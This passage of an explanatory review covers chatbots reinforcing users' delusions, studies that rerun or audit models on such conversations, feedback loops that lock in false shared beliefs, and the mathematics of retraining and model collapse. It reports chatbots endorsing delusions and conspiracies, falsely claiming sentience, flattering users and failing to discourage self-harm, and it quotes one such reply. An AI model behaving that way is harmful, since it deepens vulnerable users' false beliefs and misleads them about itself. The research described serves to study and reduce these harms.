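A delusional message from the chatbot adds less to the chatbot's next message (0.95) than one from the user does, but its influence shrinks by only about a quarter each turn. Over all later messages, that influence totals two and a half times the user's influence on the chatbot. New delusional messages also arrive before the effect of the old ones has worn off. If a chatbot has endorsed a delusion in every message for a long stretch, the estimates imply about an 80% chance that it will do so again, even if the user has stopped. A user who begins to doubt the delusion may therefore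 find that the chatbot still endorses it.

Mehta and colleagues call the chatbot a flywheel for this reason. Its influence on itself exceeded 2 log-odds at 25.8% of its messages, compared with only 2.8% for the user's influence on herself. An influence of that size multiplies the odds of a delusional message by more than seven. Chandra and colleagues' simulations leave out the chatbot's influence on itself, because their chatbot chooses each reply without considering its earlier ones.

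Slow decay explains only part of the table. The chatbot's influence on the user lasts longer than the user's influence on the chatbot and is larger from the third message on, but its total over all later messages is smaller (0.9 against 1.6). The chatbot's average influence in the logs is higher mainly because chatbots endorsed delusions more often. They sent 0.33 delusional messages per user message, while users sent 0.13 per chatbot message. Multiplying these rates by the totals gives 0.30 for the chatbot's influence and 0.21 for the user's, close to the observed averages of 0.38 and 0.24.

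A chatbot's delusional replies have a modest direct effect on users. An unbroken run of them raises an average user's chance of endorsing a delusion in a given message from about 5% to 11%. Once she starts endorsing it, her own earlier messages make her more likely to continue, and after a long run of delusional messages on both sides her chance is about 72%. Her other messages don't necessarily express doubt, since a question about dinner gets the same label as a change of mind. The estimates therefore can't show whether her belief has settled at a false fixed point.

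### Does the chatbot cause the delusion?

The two-way model relies on Granger causality, which means that one series of events improves predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. The first series may still not cause the second, just as a falling barometer helps to predict a storm without causing it. For example, if a man is becoming manic and sleeping less each night, his messages may hint at a delusion before he states it. If the chatbot responds to those hints by stating the delusion first, it will appear to lead him, even if he would have stated it himself an hour later.

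The labels make this problem worse. Compared with the majority judgment of human raters, the labelling model missed about a fifth of users' delusional messages, and about a third of the user messages it flagged were not delusional. If the model misses a user's early hint of a delusion but flags the chatbot's more explicit reply, the delusion seems to start with the chatbot. The model also saw the three messages before the one it was labelling, so it may label a user's "yes, go on" as delusional because of what the chatbot had just written. This would create a link between the labels on the chatbot's and the user's messages even if the user's belief had not changed.

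The chatbot's apparent influence on itself may also partly reflect the topic of the conversation. A conversation that stays on one imaginary discovery for forty messages will produce runs of delusional messages from both parties, whether or not the chatbot tends to stay consistent with its earlier messages. The model doesn't include a measure of topic, so its estimate of self-influence would include some of this persistence.

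The participants also selected themselves. People who blame a chatbot for their delusions are more likely to donate logs to a study of chatbot harms than people whose chatbot talked them out of a delusion, or people who never thought the chatbot mattered. Mehta and colleagues could identify the main model for 11 participants, and for 10 of them it was GPT-4o, which became notably more sycophantic after an update in April 2025. The estimates may not apply to other people or to less sycophantic chatbots.

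An experiment that encouraged delusions in some users and not others would settle the question, but it would be unethical. The randomised experiments on ordinary beliefs make it plausible that replies have some effect on delusions too. Both accounts could be partly right. Mild delusional ideas are fairly common, and whether they amount to an illness depends largely on how firmly a person holds them and how much they preoccupy and distress her. A chatbot might keep someone thinking for weeks about an idea it did not introduce.

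### Newer models in the same conversations

Researchers can use chat logs to test how a different chatbot would have replied to a user's message, though not how the user's life would have gone with that chatbot. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 people. At each user message, they gave a new model the real conversation up to that point, including the original chatbot's replies, and asked it to continue. They then discarded its answer and went on with the original transcript, so that every model was tested on the same history.

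The table shows how often some of the models displayed three behaviours. Each percentage comes from conversations that the researchers chose because the behaviour in question had occurred in them.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
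| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61.9% | 57.1% | 33.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |

GPT-4o wrote many of the original replies, but it endorsed delusions less than half as often in the rerun. This is partly because the researchers had picked out the worst stretches, and a second attempt at an unusually bad reply tends to be better. The original chatbots may also have had stored memories and hidden instructions that the test lacked. The rerun is therefore a fairer baseline for newer models than the original transcripts.

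GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, even though the chatbot's earlier turns in the conversation it was continuing contained many endorsements. A chatbot that has gone along with a delusion can therefore still stop doing so, but models differ greatly in how readily they do. Newer and larger models were not always better. Qwen3.5-397B often went along with delusions, and Moore, Mock and colleagues found that its written reasoning frequently treated the conversation as fiction or role play to justify its replies.

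GPT-5.4 behaved worse when it was given more of the earlier conversation. With 350 extra messages from before each stretch of chat, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Every 100 extra messages also raised its rate of delusional behaviours, which include claims of sentience, by about 4 percentage points. This estimate controls for how often the earlier chatbot messages showed the same behaviour, so the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with them does not explain all of the increase. The rest may come from what the user wrote or from the length of the conversation.

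### Audits with scripted and simulated users

Donated logs are scarce, so other researchers write the user's side themselves or have a language model play the user. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user drawn to conspiracies, grand theories or mystical ideas. In a conversation about vaccines, ChatGPT-4o told the user "You're not imagining a conspiracy" and offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about relabelled vials.

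Half the conversations took place in the ChatGPT app, where human assistants copied each message by hand, and half through the programming interface (API) that most researchers use. In the app, ChatGPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-4o, though it still averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per turn. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the app, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. Tests through the API can therefore overstate or understate the harmful behaviour that ordinary users see.

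The results also went out of date quickly. In an August 2025 test through the API, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, it showed much more helpful than harmful behaviour with the same opening prompts, although the model's name had not changed.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, used a fixed script instead. In late 2025, they sent 15 models the same 30 messages from a fictional man, one for each day of a month. The man is stressed and sleepless, and his odd experiences develop into psychosis, including suspicion of the AI itself. Four raters judged when each model began to treat his state as a possible mental health problem.

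Three Claude 4.5 models recognized the problem between day 3 and day 6, and on most days they advised the user to step back from the chatbot. GPT-5.1 took 7 or 14 days, depending on the version, and never gave that advice, instead offering itself as a source of support. GPT-4o took 22 days. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never recognized the problem. But early recognition is not always better. Sterna and colleagues consider Claude Haiku 4.5's response on day 3 premature, and a person with an ordinary worry might stop confiding in a chatbot that treats that worry as an illness.

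Delusions can also hide distress that a model would otherwise respond to. In simulated conversations for *Lost in Delusion* (2026), smaller open models' validating replies were unsafe 73% to 81% of the time when the user was delusional, compared with 28% to 38% when the user was equally distressed but not delusional. These models still sounded empathetic, but they validated the false belief along with the feeling.

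All these audits measure how a user's apparent belief affects the chatbot's reply. They can't measure how a real person's beliefs would change in response, because a scripted user's messages are fixed in advance and a simulated user has no life outside the chat. The audits also don't include models released after the first half of 2026.

### How common are such cases?

Nineteen logs from people who came forward can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users. In the best-known estimate, from October 2025, OpenAI said that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their messages. The company reported 800 million weekly users that month, so this is about 560,000 people.

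That number doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of people, so hundreds of thousands of users would show such signs even if chatbots didn't affect anyone's mental health. But OpenAI's method may also miss people whose delusions look like ordinary enthusiasm, such as a user who calmly works on a worthless theory of physics for months.

Medical records give a much smaller figure. Moore, Anthis and colleagues cite a review by Olsen and colleagues of a large set of psychiatric case notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. This is probably an undercount, since clinicians who don't ask about chatbots are unlikely to write about them. Dohnány and colleagues propose adding questions about chatbot use to psychiatric assessments, including whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people doubted.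 To estimate how many cases chatbots cause, researchers would also need to know how often delusions begin or worsen in similar people who don't use chatbots.

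## One model and many users: how a shared false belief can form

Each person in the donated chat logs talked to a chatbot alone, but millions of people use the same model, and the retraining loop can spread opinions from one user to another. The woman worried about her flu shot can get answers shaped partly by other users' doubts, and her own doubts can slightly affect the answers they get.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a related problem. When many people consult the same system, its biases push their decisions in the same direction. This reduces the variety of judgments that groups rely on to find and correct their errors.

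### Counting the same evidence twice

According to the *lock-in hypothesis* of Qiu and colleagues, feedback between people and AI will eventually lead a population to agree on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly change. In their mathematical model, one chatbot and N − 1 users all estimate the same fixed number, such as the rate of severe reactions to a vaccine. In every round, each of them makes a new observation that is right on average but contains random error.

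Each party keeps two estimates. The *private estimate* is the average of its own observations. The *combined belief* also includes what it has heard from others, and is the only one it shares. Every belief has a precision, the amount of evidence it claims to rest on. If one observation counts as one unit, then

new precision = own observations so far + trust × precision that others claim

The combined belief is an average of these sources, weighted in the same proportions.

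The *trust matrix* lists how much each party trusts each of the others. A trust of 0 means ignoring the other party's claimed evidence, 0.1 means counting ten units of it as one, and 1 means counting all of it. In the chatbot version, the model's trust in every user is λ1, every user's trust in the model is λ2, and users don't talk to each other.

Suppose there are 100 users (N = 101) and both kinds of trust are 0.1. The woman reports one observation, and the model counts it as a tenth of a unit. Each of the 100 users then counts a tenth of that, or 0.01 units. Across all the users, this adds up to one full extra copy of her observation, and she has counted part of it twice herself. Nobody keeps track of where the evidence came from, so the copy goes back to the model as if it were new. Each round trip multiplies the weight in circulation by

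feedback strength = (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

If trust is 0.09 on both sides, the feedback strength is 0.81, and each echo of an observation adds less weight than the last. Every observation's total weight approaches the same limit, about 5.3 times the original, so old and new evidence end up counting equally and the random errors average out.

If trust is 0.11, the strength is 1.21, so each echo of an observation adds more weight than the last. After ten round trips, the observation has 34 times its original weight. Evidence that arrived one round trip later always has less weight, so the random errors in the earliest observations permanently keep most of their influence.

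Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge on the truth if the feedback strength is 1 or less, and have no chance of doing so if it is greater than 1. The group of 100 with trust of 0.1 is exactly at the threshold, so its members still approach the truth, but their confidence grows much faster than their accuracy. With a lone user (N = 2), convergence fails only if the product of the two trusts exceeds 1, which means the user or the model has to trust the other more than itself. If each trusts the other exactly as much as itself, the product is 1 and their beliefs still converge.

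The theorem holds for the error in the combined belief, which is what the proof in the paper's appendix measures. The theorem as printed is about the private estimate instead. That can't be right, because the average of a person's own unbiased observations approaches the truth no matter how much they trust a chatbot.

### How wrong the shared belief would be

A belief counts as false in this theorem if it differs from the truth at all. The paper doesn't give the size of the error, but it follows from the model's rules. Above the threshold, the final belief is a weighted average of everyone's observations, and the weights are divided by the feedback strength every two rounds, the time one round trip takes. At a strength of 1.1, an endless conversation gives people no more usable evidence than 42 ordinary rounds.

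If 100 users have independent errors and only they make observations, then after 42 rounds the shared belief misses the truth by about 1/65 of the typical error in a single observation. The users would be far too confident in their estimate, even though it would be almost right.

Shared errors are more dangerous. Suppose everyone's sources overstate the risk by 100 reactions per million for the first ten rounds, perhaps because the first studies were flawed, and are accurate after that.

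| Feedback strength | Rounds of evidence that effectively count | Error after 1,000 rounds (reactions per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 1,000 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 42 | 38 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 87 |
| 4 | 3 | nearly 100 |

Below the threshold, 990 rounds of good evidence almost erase the early mistake, but above it much of the mistake is permanent. These false beliefs are fixed points, but not attracting ones. Once confidence is high enough, any shared belief reproduces itself, and the early evidence determines which one the group ends up with.

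The table also shows how strange the user in this model is. At a strength of 1.1, the estimate from her own observations is off by 1 reaction per million, while her combined belief is off by 38. She never compares that belief with the thousand rounds of evidence she has against it.

### What would keep the loop below its threshold

If trust stays the same as N grows, tiny amounts are enough to meet the condition when N is in the millions. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and that a poll of 5 million people may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends. If the model divides a fixed total of trust among its users, λ1 shrinks as N grows, so adding users does not strengthen the feedback. With a total of 1, the feedback strength is λ2, and users would have to trust the model more than their own evidence to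 cross the threshold. The paper does not estimate either kind of trust for a real chatbot.

In the model, fact-checking breaks the loop only if it makes people trust the chatbot less. Users already receive fresh, unbiased evidence every round, and above the threshold this doesn't prevent the false belief. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but their theorem for changing trust requires the feedback strength to stay above 1 throughout. If a loss of trust brings it below 1, the false belief fades fairly quickly. For example, if the combined beliefs implied a million times more evidence than users had gathered, and the feedback strength then fell to 0.5, the excess would halve on every round trip and be gone after about twenty. Real people remember their convictions, so they would probably recover more slowly.

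Models also learn from sources other than opinion, for example by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. Such evidence does not change the threshold unless developers also give users' opinions less weight. With 100 users and trust of 0.14 on both sides, the feedback strength is 1.96. Halving the model's trust in its users lowers it to 0.98.

The most direct remedy would be to count each piece of evidence once. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to do this. Each prompt contained several reports and identified those that only relayed an earlier one. After ordinary training on the correct probabilities, one model, Qwen3-4B, still shifted its odds by a factor of about 2.7 on average when given eight relays that added no evidence. Adding a penalty for any change after a relay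 cut this factor to about 1.1, and the model still responded to new evidence. The benefit carried over to a simulation in which greater confidence from the model caused more relayed reports to come back to it. But Huang and colleagues supplied the origin of every report, whereas a thumbs-up or a chat message rarely includes the origin of the user's opinion.

### Whose evidence the model passes on

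A shared model can also distort a population's beliefs by giving some people's evidence more weight than others'. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues study this in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026), using a mathematical model in which each person gets one piece of evidence at the start and then repeatedly averages the opinions of people they listen to. An AI trains on everyone's current opinions and sends back a summary, which people include in their averages. The mathematical model doesn't track confidence, so nobody in it becomes overconfident. Everyone eventually agrees, and the error is the distance between this consensus and the plain average of all the original evidence.

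Suppose two thirds of people belong to a majority group, and two members of the same group are five times as likely to be connected as two people from different groups. Without AI, the majority has 76% of the influence on the consensus, because its members mostly hear each other. Suppose an AI then summarizes opinions, weighting everyone equally, and each person gives its summary a weight of 30%. By Acemoglu and colleagues' formula, the majority's share of influence falls to 71% if the AI's output is 90% current opinion and 10% its own past output, and to 68% if the proportions are reversed. In both cases, the AI brings the majority's influence closer to its share of the population, because it gives the minority more weight than most majority members do. The effect is larger when the AI updates slowly, because current opinions already reflect the majority's extra influence.

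Developers don't know how segregated a society is or which groups rely on AI the most, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any weighting of the training data improves the consensus across a wide range of these conditions. They prove that essentially no weighting does if the AI updates faster than a certain speed. If the data overrepresent the majority strongly enough (more than 80% of the weight in this example), the AI worsens the consensus at every level of segregation. Favouring the minority helps only at intermediate levels of segregation.

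If several specialised AIs each learn about one topic, only from the group with first-hand knowledge of it, beliefs on every topic improve. Replacing them with one general model makes beliefs on at least one topic worse. This depends on knowing who is well informed, and on that group relying on its own AI more than outsiders do. On vaccine safety, people also disagree about who is well informed.

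### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to see whether lock-in could happen in ordinary language. The topics came from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, such as whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not retiring. In each round, every simulated person consulted an "authority", played by the same model, and then restated their belief in under ten words. Their instructions described the authority as an expert, but it got its opinions from the group.

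GPT-4.1 rated each belief on a scale from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end. On the Ginsburg question, beliefs began in two clusters with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost all were close to 0.9. Opinions on all four topics converged near 0.9 or 0.1, and eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs gave similar results.

The instructions may explain some of this, because they told agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which discourages answers near the middle. Because these questions have no agreed answer, the simulation can show that agents converge, but not that they converge on a falsehood. The agents also received no new evidence during the runs, so the simulation doesn't test whether evidence could have broken the consensus.

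Language models may also converge for reasons that don't apply to people. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models trained to be helpful tend toward consensus, even without instructions to play a character. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites findings that simulated people drift toward the underlying model's biases and only partly follow the personalities they are given.

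*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) tested groups of models on factual claims and found that the results depended heavily on the choice of model. Groups of very small models became confident of known falsehoods, but their belief in true claims rose just as fast, so they were agreeing with whatever they heard. In groups of twelve larger agents, average belief in false claims ended at 73% for one Qwen model and 79% for one Gemma model, but at 14% for a Llama model and 35% for another Gemma model. A simulation with a single model therefore can't show that lock-in is a general tendency, even among machines.

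### Changes in what people asked ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in among real users. They analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year through a separate website. They reasoned that if models feed users' ideas back to them, those ideas should become less varied, especially when a new model trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

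They first removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use. A language model then extracted about 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", from the rest, and software arranged them in a tree with specific concepts at the bottom and broad clusters above. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. Its measure, *lineage diversity*, takes random pairs of concepts from people's messages and finds the smallest cluster that contains both:

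diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size / cluster size) / log(tree size)

In a tree of a million concepts, the score is 1 if every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both. It is 0.5 if the smallest cluster containing each pair has 1,000 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

Over the whole year, diversity on moral, political and religious subjects fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both changes were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved specialised work from one model to the other, but they doubt that this explains such a large difference on these subjects.

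The changes at version updates were more consistent. The site switched to a new version three times in periods with enough data, and each time the trend in lineage diversity turned significantly downward. The evidence was weakest for the last GPT-3.5 update, where only two of six diversity measures showed a significant fall and one showed a nearly significant rise.

A change in who was using the site could produce the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues therefore followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for each person's identity, language, length of use and other factors. Diversity fell after each update on all six measures, but the drop was significant on only two, and p was 0.07 on the main measure. This makes a change of users a less likely explanation, at least for the most active users, but other events near the update dates could still be responsible. Qiu and colleagues call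 the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

Even if the updates caused the drops, the retraining loop may not be involved. A new version that is better at certain tasks or writes differently could change what people ask without having learned anything from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues assume that each version had trained on data from people like those in WildChat, but they could not check what data OpenAI used.

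The measure is also very sensitive to exact repeats. In the million-concept tree, if 1% of pairs were identical and all the others completely unrelated, the score would be 0.33. A modest rise in people asking about the same news story could therefore look like a large loss of diversity. A population learning the truth would also come to agree, so lower diversity does not necessarily mean more error.

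### People who learned from a model that had learned from people

Laboratory experiments can trace bias from people to a model and on to other people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as sad.

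Another 50 people judged faces with this network's help. On each of 300 trials, they answered alone, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers grew more biased. They answered "sad" 50% of the time before working with the network and 61% of the time by the last block of trials.

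The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were right only 63% of the time. When a picture gives little clue to the answer, a network makes fewer mistakes by guessing the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random answers, 53% of which were "sad". It then called every set sad. When they trained it on correct answers and switched just enough of them to make 53% "sad", it was no more biased than its data. This could matter for chatbots, because people's opinions on hard questions are also inconsistent and lean slightly one way.

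The bias did not grow when people replaced the network. Participants who had studied the first group's answers said "sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more than that group, and a further group who saw their answers picked up no bias. In two more versions, the researchers mislabelled the source. Participants said "sad" 55% of the time both when they thought the network's answers came from a person and when they thought human answers came from an AI. The network's more consistent bias and people's respect for AI therefore both seem to contribute to the growth in bias.

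A bias of 3 points grew to 15 in the network and was 11 in the new participants, which would make the feedback strength nearly 4. But this was only one pass, since Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the people the first had influenced. The participants also had half a second to look at the faces, presumably had no strong views about them, and could not check their answers, whereas people asking about vaccines have more information to judge by.

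In another task, participants estimated what share of a group of dots was moving to the right. Those who worked with an accurate algorithm improved, while those who worked with one that overestimated by 25 percentage points became biased by 2 to 5 points, depending on how long they used it. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally.

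Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed white men. People asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces chose the white man 32% of the time before viewing these pictures and 38% afterward. Choices did not change significantly in a group that saw abstract patterns instead. The researchers did not test how long any of these effects last.

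### Are people's ideas becoming more alike?

The evidence that chatbots make people's ideas more similar is stronger than the evidence that they spread false beliefs. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which each person who used ChatGPT produced more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because the model had suggested similar things to different people. A review of 19 studies by de Rooij and Biskjaer, cited in *Doom Researching* (2026), found a small but statistically significant effect of this kind, which was stronger when the task restricted what people could suggest.

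Using different chatbots may offer less protection against shared false beliefs than it seems to. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared three years of models and found that their answers to open-ended prompts had become more similar.

The evidence from published writing is more mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. Vocabulary became about 19% more varied on one measure, although it should have narrowed if chatbots were making researchers write alike. Sentence lengths varied as much as before. The only sign of growing similarity was that shared four-word phrases were about a tenth more common from 2021 to 2025 than in the previous decade. Most earlier evidence of lost variety came from controlled experiments or from comparisons of model and human text. Researchers writing a paper also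 have their own data, co-authors and reviewers, which add ideas from outside the chat.

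## Repeated retraining: when it settles, and on what

Glickman and Sharot's experiment went through the retraining loop only once, but a company that keeps updating a chatbot goes through it many times. The theory of performative prediction describes when repeated retraining stops changing a model. A result from July 2026 extended the theory to describe what the model has learned by then.

### Retraining as a mathematical procedure

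A model has parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which the theory writes together as θ. The *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the data that each possible model would induce. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly model θ does on a data point z. A model's *performative risk* is its average loss on its own induced data:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, because changing the model changes both the predictions and the data. Ordinary retraining ignores the effect on the data. In its idealised form, *repeated risk minimisation*, developers collect data from the current model and switch to whichever model would have done best on it:

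next θ = the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(current θ)

A performatively stable model is one that this rule leaves unchanged, while the performative optimum is the model with the lowest PR. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. Developers can retrain on the data a model induces and see whether the model changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would need to know how well every other model would perform on the data that model would induce.

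Some problems have no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. Real outcomes can also change abruptly with the forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools in Wisconsin, where students get extra help if their predicted score is below a cutoff, and their chances of graduating change abruptly at that cutoff.

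### Why weak reactions let retraining settle

The central theorem of Perdomo and colleagues rules out such jumps. It uses three constants:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how strongly the data react. If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε units, measured as the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one set into the other.
- β, the *smoothness*, limits how much a change in the data matters for training. Training follows the slope of the loss, and moving the data by one unit changes that slope by at most β.
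- γ, the *strong convexity*, describes how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. In a steep bowl (large γ), a small change in slope barely moves the lowest point. In a shallow one, it moves the lowest point a long way.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

To see why, take two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the slope of the loss at any point differs by at most βεd between the two sets of data. The best model for the first set has zero slope on that set, so its slope on the second set is at most βεd. Since the slope grows by at least γ for every unit of distance from the bottom of the bowl, the best model for the second set can be at most βεd/γ away. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, each retraining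 step is at most that fraction of the one before, so the model settles. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged.

In the biased-coin example from the start, the factor is 0.2. Developers who begin with a forecast of 50% move to 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and approach the stable forecast of 75%.

The theorem's conditions are hard to relax. If the loss is linear rather than bowl-shaped, nothing stops training from going to an extreme, and Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can swing between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly the data react to the model. If ε is at least γ/β, retraining never settles in some problems, though it may still settle in others.

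### A stable model can be the worst one

Repeated retraining can converge to a stable model that performs poorly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable models lie within 2Lε/γ of the optimum, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes as the data change. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which this bound is too large to be informative and the only stable model is the worst possible one.

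In their example, model θ induces data z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². If θ is a bus company's level of service, from 0 to 1, and z is demand, then negative loss is the company's profit. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, full service attracts demand of 0.8, and the profit, θz − θ²/2, is 0.30.

For any fixed demand, the most profitable level of service equals that demand. The company therefore cuts service to 0.8, expecting profit to rise to 0.32. But with fewer buses, demand falls to 0.64 and profit to 0.19. The company cuts service again to match, and profit falls to 0.12. Based on the existing data, the company expects each cut to raise profit, but profit falls once passengers respond. The process ends with no buses, no passengers and no profit, and the company then has no data from which to infer that it should run buses.

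Miller and colleagues show that this happens whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which the earlier theorem guarantees convergence. If the response is weaker than γ/(2β), running no buses really is best. If it is stronger than γ/β, calculation shows that the company would keep expanding until it reached full service, the most profitable level. So weak feedback makes retraining more likely to settle, but it doesn't make the result better.

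Stability is therefore not evidence of quality. A chatbot could end up like the bus company if people learn to ask for evidence only from chatbots that usually provide it. A developer who reduced the evidence in replies to match demand would then see demand fall further.

### What retraining settles on

Hardt asks what a model learns if part of its training target does not depend on the model at all. In his version of the video-platform example, the platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video. Average watch time is

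αf\* + βf

where f\* is the stable signal, such as the video's quality, and f is the platform's current prediction. α is the strength of the signal and β is now the strength of the feedback, a different quantity from the smoothness above. The platform also adds a penalty, δ, on large predictions, a standard technique called regularisation. Minimising squared error then gives the update

f(t+1) = (αf\* + βf(t)) / (1 + δ)

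Setting f(t+1) equal to f(t) gives the fixed point, αf\*/(1 + δ − β). Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from this point by β/(1 + δ), so the predictions converge if |β| < 1 + δ. The table shows three cases with α = 0.2 and initial predictions of zero, with values given as multiples of f\*.

| Feedback (β) | Penalty (δ) | First four rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.20, 0.34, 0.44, 0.51 | 0.67 |
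| 1.5 | 0 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.95, 1.63 | never |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.23, 0.27 | 0.40 |

The second case has a fixed point at −0.4f\*, but retraining moves nearby predictions away from it. Predictions at that point would rank the videos in reverse order of quality.

The penalty also determines whether early mistakes persist. Suppose the first model favoured videos with loud thumbnails, a trait unrelated to f\*. After ten rounds, about 3% of that bias remains in the first case and 6% in the third, but in the second it has grown 58-fold.

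For this simple kind of feedback, retraining converges under the condition in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem, because the penalty makes the loss function curve more steeply around its minimum. Hardt adds that a large enough penalty makes retraining settle on predictions proportional to the stable signal, even when the model's influence is much stronger than that signal. The predictions are then ranked correctly, although their sizes are wrong.

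When only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed size after every round. Hardt proves that the predictions then converge to the ranking given by f\*, however strong the positive feedback is, unless they start exactly opposite to it. Each round multiplies the error, measured as an angle, by roughly β/(α + β). With α = 0.2 and β = 1.5, that factor is 0.88. With β = 20, it is 0.99, and removing 90% of the error would take about 230 rounds.

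Even in less extreme cases, retraining can take a long time to settle. Hardt says that if a click is 90% due to display ranking and 10% due to quality, retraining will still settle on quality eventually. By his formula, removing 90% of the initial error would take 22 rounds, or nearly two years of monthly retraining.

The ranking also depends on feedback being equally strong for every item. Suppose the stable parts of two videos' watch times are 0.20 and 0.16, but feedback is 0.5 for the first and 0.7 for the second, perhaps because the second has a more enticing title. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 0.40 and 0.53, so the second video is wrongly ranked above the first. Hardt allows for such differences and notes that the result need not be proportional to f\*.

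If the feedback stays constant over time, developers can measure it without waiting for the predictions to converge. In the first row of the table, predictions rise by 0.14 between the first and second rounds and by 0.098 between the second and third. The second increase is 0.7 times the first, and this ratio is β. Hardt shows that developers can then calculate the stable signal directly from β. If users' reactions are also changing for other reasons, the ratio reflects those changes as well as β.

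### Models that learn from their own output

The retraining loop also runs through published text, because people publish what chatbots write and companies train new models on it. Hardt treats this as the same problem, with human text as the stable signal. If a share λ of the training text comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh human text, each round multiplies the model's distance from the distribution of human text by λ. When 90% of the training text is model-written, the distance halves in about seven rounds.

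The model still converges on human text if the human share shrinks slowly enough over time. It converges when the successive shares are one half, a third, a quarter and so on, but if they are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half the original error remains forever.

Companies usually keep old data, which makes retraining settle more slowly. Suppose developers add text to a growing pool every round, and a tenth of each addition is written by people. Hardt proves that the error then falls roughly as t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. The pool contains so much earlier model output that a new batch of human text hardly changes it.

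These results assume unlimited samples. With them, a model trained only on its own output would never change, because its training data would exactly match what it already produces. With finite samples, it loses information. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this *model collapse*. If an opinion appears in one of every thousand texts and the next model trains on a thousand texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. In their simplest model, an opinion that drops out can never return. Rare material disappears first, and eventually only one kind of output is left.

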